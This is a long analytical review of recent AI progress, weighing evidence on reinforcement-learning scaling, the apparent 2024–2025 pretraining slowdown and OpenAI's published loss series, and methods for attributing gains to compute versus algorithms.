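Reasoning models differ from their predecessors in both their training and the length of their answers. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then extended the trend line to the shorter answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between the line and the older model's score is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

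| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch had used the same two models and credited training and longer thinking about equally. It counted the improvement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off as a gain from training. But even then, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model, and Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to longer output rather than to training.

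Ord's division describes well where the points appear, at least for this pair of models, but it can't show what caused them. By Ord's account, RL taught the model to productively use reasoning up to 30 times as long. Without that training, the older model might have gained little from reasoning for longer. As with the model recipes and datasets in Patel and Han's experiment, part of the improvement needs both changes, so no single percentage is the true share due to training or to longer reasoning.

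### How performance grows with RL compute

For a bounded score such as the share of problems solved, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half, with A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. With these values, four times C_mid gives 91% of the total gain and ten times C_mid gives 98%, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

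The ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, which the model saw many times. In an earlier version of the recipe, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. More compute alone could not have matched this improvement, as was also true of the new recipe for repeated text. Allowing longer solutions slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling. Using a larger model raised it too, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

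Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and measured the share of problems each got wrong, L:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The learning rate k rises with the number of parameters N but levels off, with much smaller gains beyond 32 billion parameters. Training could reuse each problem up to 25 times without noticeable harm, compared with about four passes for ordinary text. Training on mathematics improved performance in coding and science only slightly, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

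If errors followed a power law with no floor, they would eventually disappear, which contradicts the ceiling found by Khatri and colleagues. Most experiments are too short to tell which formula is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, results for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those for the model trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

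With a large model and a good supply of tasks, gains from reinforcement learning (RL) can stay logarithmic for a long time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes this steady trend over thousands of RL steps in a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Its developers used no other company's model as a teacher, so distillation from a stronger reasoning model can't explain its gains.

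Models need more reinforcement learning (RL) compute to learn harder reasoning. In experiments with artificial logic problems, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that training compute grew as D^γ, where D is the number of reasoning steps. The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the most expressive. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubled the compute for the simplest logic and multiplied it by about six for the most expressive.

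### What RL adds to a pretrained model

Pretraining affects both a model's score at the start of RL and how fast that score improves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they had enough compute to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL, and models with longer pretraining improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics.

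The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million parameters. At small budgets, it was better to finish pretraining first. These percentages may not carry over to large language models, but they support the view that laboratories had good reason to shift compute towards RL once their pretrained models were strong.

Some skills may be hard to add after pretraining. Allen-Zhu argues that fine-tuning can't teach a model basic reasoning operations unless it lasts about as long as pretraining, and recommends mixing reasoning examples into the pretraining text from early on.

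Researchers still dispute whether RL creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. When Cheng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B on mathematics, the model usually became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. It had apparently dropped some approaches that occasionally worked. But on a planning task called BoxNet, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

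They also found that the average number of different strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the solutions after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model never used it. On easy chess puzzles, RL mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never played.

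### Ord's case that cheap RL scaling is ending

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's charts to compare the effects of increasing RL compute and compute per answer. For o1, 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the improvement from 100 times more compute per answer. At that rate, matching the larger improvement would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The training curve for o3 was consistent with this.

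Increasing RL added little to the total cost of training at first because developers had started with so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimates that an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which is infeasible. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected RL to produce perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5. After that, developers would have to rely on longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

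Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, but it disputes the slope and the claim that the added cost lasts. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, so Ord had to infer the slope from a few unlabelled points. Methods have also improved. The recipe of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much lower compute. If the slope in Ord's comparison doubled, RL would need 100 times more compute, rather than 10,000 times more, to match the gain from using 100 times more compute per answer.

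The cost of a given ability also falls quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, and the cost fell roughly threefold. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, though benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small distilled models that contribute to this trend. This is good evidence against the claim that the cost of any particular task will stay high, but using the newest model on the hardest tasks is still expensive.

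Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that progress relies on inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to the human cost of the same task. A model that moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks may use eight times as many tokens, but a human would also need eight times as long, so the increase in tokens alone doesn't count as inference scaling. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't rely on inference scaling in this sense, although its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea.

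Redwood's objection weakens the inference that models are becoming less and less economical because their answers are getting longer. It doesn't affect Ord's analysis of Claude, which compared answers to the same questions. Researchers could test the inference by comparing the growth rate of the cost of running the best models with that of the length of the tasks they can complete.

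## Whether pretraining still improves at the largest scale

Reasoning models arrived as many people in the industry were losing faith in pretraining. Reports of disappointing large models had begun to circulate in late 2024, and for about a year the public evidence seemed to support them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their pretraining losses, which barely changed for a long time and then fell steeply in 2026.

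### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next large models were falling short of expectations. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of those press reports, an OpenAI model code-named Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's staff said the next Gemini was improving more slowly than they had expected, despite more data and processing power. Claude 3.5 Opus fell behind schedule, and anonymous sources at Anthropic said its performance was disappointing for its size and cost.

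Part of the problem was a shortage of good text that developers had not already used. Synthetic text had not made up for the shortage, and OpenAI employees said training on it had made Orion too much like earlier models.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no evidence of levelling off, though he added that it could happen at any time. But Ilya Sutskever, who had once thought a big enough network with enough data was guaranteed to succeed, now said the 2010s had been the age of scaling.

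The story about Orion is weaker evidence than it seems that pretraining has stopped improving with scale. Compute only quadruples between the first quarter of a training run and its end. By the 2020 scaling law, four times as much compute lowers loss by about 7%, so a power law would predict roughly a modest improvement after that point, not another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, took it as showing both the power and the limits of pretrained models. That May, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, the largest known pretraining runs at the time, didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute. It also noted that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models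 in many respects, and that its reinforcement learning had probably not been very effective. Because users were comparing a strong pretrained model with weak post-training to smaller models that had learned to reason, the comparison couldn't show whether pretraining itself had stopped improving with scale. Outsiders also had no loss figures to check.

### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted to persuade laboratories to agree on common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. OpenAI measured every model's loss before post-training, using the same held-out text from its internal codebase.

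The table gives the main values that OpenAI and others have stated. The figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. Microsoft measured its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

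| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44.1% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 46.8% |

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4. The fall began with GPT-5.3. Thezvi reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, and Microsoft puts the later GPT-5.6 Sol in the same range as its own 0.819. GPT-6.2 Astra was far lower than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model was lower still. The model at 0.76 was probably GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in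 *gw's Shortform*, guesses from the chart's labels that one of the mathematical results came from GPT-6.2 or an internal model with the same pretraining.

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits are needed to store that text with it. A program of 10,000 tokens would take up about 13,000 bits at o3's loss and about 11,000 at a loss of 0.76.

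### How sharp the change was

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the series two days after its release. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving the internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

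The factor of seven depends on the earlier line, which averages a fast period with a slow one. GPT-4 came out about a year after the first GPT-3.5 models, and its loss was 0.08 lower. Over the next two years, up to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.01. Progress in 2026 was dozens of times faster than in those two years, but perhaps twice as fast as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It could therefore be a return to the earlier pace, or a somewhat faster one, after a long slowdown. The new rate is also much less certain than its three decimal places suggest, because only a few of the models came out after the breakpoint.

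The flat stretch contains fewer pretraining runs than models. OpenAI probably made o1 from GPT-4o, and the series measures models before post-training, so two products with the same loss may share one pretraining run. The same may be true at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, although each was more capable than the last.

GPT-4.5 is the exception most relevant to the claims of 2024. It was a much larger model, and it predicted the test text clearly better than anything OpenAI had trained before or would release for another year. Pretraining at a larger scale had therefore lowered the loss, even though the model disappointed its users. OpenAI then returned to smaller models and concentrated on post-training, for the reasons given in the previous section.

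In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the series as support for his argument from the year before that pretraining was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. The fall of 2026 supports this view. For the years before it, the data better fit thezvi's reading that progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5.

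Even that reading may understate progress in pretraining, because a flat loss can hide gains in efficiency. If a laboratory finds a way to reach GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute and uses it to make a cheaper model, the loss stays the same, but the compute-equivalent gain is 10. In 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* guessed that the compute needed for a given loss had recently been shrinking by somewhat less than a factor of three a year, which would be slower progress than before but still substantial. It attributed the slowdown partly to developers shifting their focus from lowering loss to reinforcement learning and to data that helps more with useful tasks.

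### Whether the fall is real

The test text comes entirely from one company's code and, as OpenAI admits, is small, so each loss is uncertain. But every model was tested on the same text, so unusually easy or hard passages affect all the losses similarly and largely cancel out in comparisons. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 may well be noise. The fall of about 0.14 from o3 to the model at 0.76 is 70 times larger and is unlikely to be sampling error.

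Tokenisers are a more serious complication. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a larger vocabulary, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Suppose GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 on 1,000 tokens of code, or 910 in total, and the new tokeniser needs only 950 tokens for the same code. An equally good model would now have an average loss of 910/950, or 0.958. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6%, compared with less than 1% without the correction.

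An uncorrected switch of this kind would make the plateau look flatter than it was. It can't explain the fall, because OpenAI made the switch in 2024. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that laboratories may need to report bits per byte instead, which doesn't depend on how the text is split:

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The hardest objection to answer is that newer models may have trained on more text that resembles the test. OpenAI concedes the general point in a footnote, where it explains that it left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given their training data, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. The models of 2026 could have the opposite bias. Coding has become one of the main uses of language models, so developers have good reason to add more and better code to the training mix.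 Raschka lists choosing how much code to include among the dull work that still brings gains. A model trained on a mix with more code would predict OpenAI's codebase better, but might be no better at predicting a novel or a medical paper.

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Results from two other companies make an artefact less likely. Thezvi quotes Microsoft's announcement that MAI-2 Base uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI's models, so its loss of 0.819 is directly comparable with theirs. That is much lower than GPT-4.5's loss, and Microsoft presumably didn't have OpenAI's private code to train on. A model can therefore reach a loss in this range without training on that code, though a general shift towards code could have helped Microsoft's model too.

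On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's losses for a separate series of models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Kaplan, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, shows loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's series ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model's loss is sharply lower, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's numbers can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, as Microsoft's can, but an error specific to OpenAI's test would not also produce a drop at Anthropic.

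Pachocki argues that lower loss has brought new abilities, most recently in mathematics and cybersecurity. If so, the models must have learned more than the habits of OpenAI's programmers. Thezvi objects that everything about these models was improving at once, so a mathematical breakthrough at a loss of 0.76 doesn't prove that the lower loss caused it. The breakthrough is still mildly reassuring about the measurement, because a change in the amount of code alone would be less likely to coincide with solutions to open problems.

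The combined evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that pretraining had stopped improving for good. How much it improved on text in general is less certain. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest possible error on this text. If it is 0.3, the fall from o3's 0.902 to 0.76 removed 24% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same fall removed 47%.

### Why the loss fell

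More compute, better methods and better data could each have lowered the loss, and OpenAI's chart doesn't distinguish between them because it plots loss against dates. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It gives less credit to AI systems that automate research, although these systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI is best placed to know, but its account doesn't separate research from compute, and "research" could mean a new architecture or a better dataset.

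gw gives the most detailed outside account and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had much more computing power than it had used in earlier pretraining runs, so it could follow Spud with larger runs in quick succession. The biggest training runs last three to four months, according to outside estimates, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a few overlapping runs.

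As gw says, this is a default explanation to test others against. It fits the dates and doesn't require research to have suddenly sped up. It also explains why the change was so abrupt, because improvements that OpenAI would normally have introduced one model at a time arrived together. GPT-4.5 fits this explanation slightly less well, since its lower loss shows that the attempts to scale up had not failed completely.

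If gw is right, extending the new trend is risky, because a backlog of research and unused computing power can run out, and the loss would then fall more slowly. At METR's rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks AI systems could conceivably produce a flood of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which could make the loss fall faster.

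Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate" model and a "lightly looped" one. Stargate is OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. A looped transformer passes each token through some of its layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. If the description is accurate, OpenAI changed its hardware and architecture together. An exact parameter count would also not reveal the training compute, because the formula 6ND assumes that each token uses each parameter once.

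A rough calculation shows how differently the credit could fall. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls as C^−0.05, going from 0.902 to 0.76 would take about 30 times as much compute:

(0.902 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) ≈ 30

That law came from small models and web text, so 30 is only an illustration. If methods and data had not improved, OpenAI would have needed 30 times as much compute. If better methods and data had cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year for two years, or 9 in total, OpenAI would have needed only a little over three times as much. The curve on the chart would look the same in both cases.

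Raschka therefore asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the models of 2024 and 2026 lay on one smooth curve, compute alone could explain the fall. If the newer models lay well below the older models' curve, the vertical gap would be due to changes in methods and data, and the horizontal distance between the curves would be the compute-equivalent gain from those changes. Separating the effect of methods from that of data would require more evidence, such as losses on several kinds of text, or results from models trained with old and new recipes on the same dataset.

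Anthropic has released one fact of this kind. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect and another of Kaplan's co-authors in 2020, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. They used less than a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest pretraining runs, so reaching the frontier this year evidently didn't require a run that large. But McCandlish's figure is only an upper bound, and there is no figure for Anthropic's earlier models to compare it with, so the compute behind each Claude model may still have grown several times over from a lower base. His statement also doesn't cover the unreleased November model, whose loss fell so sharply.

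## How researchers divide the credit between compute and everything else

Suppose a model scores 10 points on a test. A new method alone would raise the score to 20, more compute alone would raise it to 30, and both together would raise it to 70. How many of the 60 extra points should go to compute?

If the developer adds compute first, the score rises from 10 to 30, so compute is credited with 20 points and the method with the remaining 40. If the developer adds the method first, compute raises the score from 20 to 70 and is credited with 50 points. Compute's share of the improvement is therefore 33% in the first order and 83% in the second, although the four results are the same.

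The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each cause's added gain over every order in which the causes could be introduced. This gives compute 35 points and the method 25. Each cause gets credit for the gain it produces alone (20 points for compute, 10 for the method) plus half of the 30 points that require both. The equal split is only a convention, because removing either cause would lose all 30.

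Researchers also need all four scores. Experiments on small models can provide them, as in the swaps of single components or Patel and Han's grid of recipes and datasets. But nobody has trained an LSTM with today's largest compute budgets, so studies of large models fit a formula to results from released models and use it to estimate the missing scores. The shares of credit therefore depend on the formula too.

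### Progress as a trend over time

The best-known study of this kind, by Ho and colleagues, covers 2012 to 2023. It takes the Chinchilla formula and adds the publication date:

L = E + A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b set how quickly parameters and data become more effective. If b were 0.7, for example, one token would be as effective as two were a year earlier.

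Ho and colleagues fitted variants of this formula to 231 models tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. To choose among about 90 variants, they left out one model at a time and checked how well each variant predicted the omitted model's loss. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. Their preprint gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which they widened to 2 to 22 months in the published version. With a halving time of 22 months, the compute needed would have fallen only about 30-fold over nine years.

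The 22,000-fold efficiency gain is an extrapolation of the central estimate from 2014, the date of the earliest model with known compute, to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold in that time. Together, the two increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, with compute accounting for 58% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive because no models in their data show a gain of even 10,000-fold. When they directly compared two older models with newer ones that matched them, the halving times were longer, at about 12 and 17 months.

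They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models. The published version gives these shares, among others:

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |
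| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% |

From results like these, they credit scale with 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms with 5 to 40%.

The last column depends heavily on publication dates, because efficiency in this formula changes only with the date. The formula therefore treats all models from the same year as having equally good methods. Moving from the LSTM to the transformer changed the whole architecture, but the two models came out only two years apart, so the efficiency trend gets just 18% of the credit. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 9.6, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The formula also can't separate better text from better use of the same text, so "algorithms" here includes data quality.

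Researchers credit any improvement that scale doesn't explain to better methods, much as economists credit growth that labour and capital don't explain to technical progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this accounting is wrong when methods and compute depend on each other. In its extreme example, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it, so if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, however many algorithms researchers invented.

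*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that the compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Because of this growth, improvements that depend on scale would look like steady yearly progress in this formula. Developers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for better ways to use small runs, so researchers can't tell from the historical record how much progress developers would have made without more compute.

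### When laboratories choose their own compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem. Laboratories differ in the quality of their methods, and they decide how much data to use after seeing how well those methods work. Suppose the best laboratory can lead the market with a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs a huge one to keep up, and their models have similar losses. A statistician who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that extra data hardly helps and credit too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

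The estimate can also be too low. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best engineers, the model attributes the effect of the engineers' skill to data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 93% a year when better methods went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with more data (+0.5).

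Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated progress. Its exponent for data, β, is about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by this exponent, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the rate could be nine times too high. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold.

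However, part of the gap between the exponents arises simply because Ho and colleagues mostly left out the floor, E, while the experiments included it, so the two exponents aren't directly comparable. The 2020 scaling law for data also has no floor, and its exponent is 0.095. By that standard, 0.04 is too low by a factor of about 2.4, and the corrected gain from 2014 to 2023 would be roughly 70-fold. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that Whitfill's ninefold correction is too large and that the original total could still be far too high.

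Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". In controlled experiments, researchers avoid the problem by choosing the compute themselves, but they can afford such experiments only at small scale.

### What raised the best scores from 2022 to 2025

A newer study credits compute with more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted this equation:

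ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and c is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. The term δ is the progress shared by all developers in a given period, ν is the developer's own advantage, and ε is the remaining variation specific to the individual model.

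The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. To express another effect as compute, Mertens and colleagues divide it by β and raise 10 to the result. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period and the last, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

Developers also differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. These advantages include good datasets and help from stronger teacher models, so they don't reflect better algorithms alone. Even within one developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

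A Shapley division of the variation among all 809 models gives compute 32%, developers 14%, shared progress about 7% and individual models 47%. Compute dominates only at the frontier, where it grew about 5,000-fold. The equation divides two changes in log-odds as follows:

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model to reach 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
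| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The study's headline claim is that compute explains 80 to 90% of the leading models' scores. It explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Compute's contribution to the improvement between these two models is larger than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 scored much lower than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

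The smaller effects are less stable than a single figure of 7.5 suggests. Shared progress was estimated at 0.70 by the middle period and 0.69 by the last, which would mean that it stopped in 2024. The same calculation gives only 2.2-fold shared progress for the ten major developers alone, which is not statistically distinguishable from none, but 51-fold for the larger half of those developers' models. The sample also contains fewer independent training runs than its size implies, because 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data come from just 211 base models. Many of those entries are fine-tuned versions of a base model.

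On MATH level 5, a test of difficult mathematics, Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained about three quarters of the leading scores. Progress shared across developers was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, while compute efficiency varied 186-fold among models from the same developer. Some developers may have trained specifically for mathematics, which would widen the differences between models with similar compute.

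### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A 5,000-fold rise puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though OpenAI has never published a figure. For GPT-4.5 and 15 other models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates of parameters and tokens from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by Alan D. Thompson.

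A training total of 4 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) is implausible given the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, the total was between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, reaching 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips would have taken more than three years.

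Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites outside estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 2.1 × 10²⁶, within the range estimated from the hardware. Epoch's table lists a lower figure for GPT-4.5, but Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores, so it can't be used to measure how compute affects those scores.

The overestimate probably comes from counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. *GPT 4*, on Thompson's site, lists 1.76 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens for GPT-4. Six times the product of these figures is 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times Epoch's estimate. Using the roughly 200 billion active parameters that Interconnects mentions instead gives 1.9 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch's estimate. For GPT-4.5, Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses of 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Even if all 5 trillion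 were active for every token, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 130 trillion tokens to use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Thompson (2026) describes the model size estimates as uncertain by about a factor of two. Some have held up well, including 3 trillion total parameters for Grok 3, which xAI's chief executive later confirmed. But Thompson uses jumps on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, to help estimate undisclosed sizes. A regression of MMLU-Pro scores on those sizes will therefore show a relationship partly because Thompson assumed one when estimating them.

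Compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 depends on the figure used for GPT-4.5. The next table keeps the rest of the equation fixed and uses two values of β, the main one and the lower one that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger half of the major developers' models.

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Compute's share, β = 0.79 | Compute's share, β = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
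| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (used in the study) | 114% | 68% |
| 5.7 × 10²⁶ (top of the hardware range) | 88% | 52% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ (ten times GPT-4) | 74% | 44% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ (bottom of the hardware range) | 67% | 40% |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too low, because overestimating the compute of the largest models also makes β look smaller among large models. Compute therefore remains the largest contributor in this comparison, accounting for perhaps two thirds to nine tenths of the gain. With GPT-4.5's compute corrected to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model's own effect relative to Llama 2 70B shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.3, which removes most of its apparent inefficiency.

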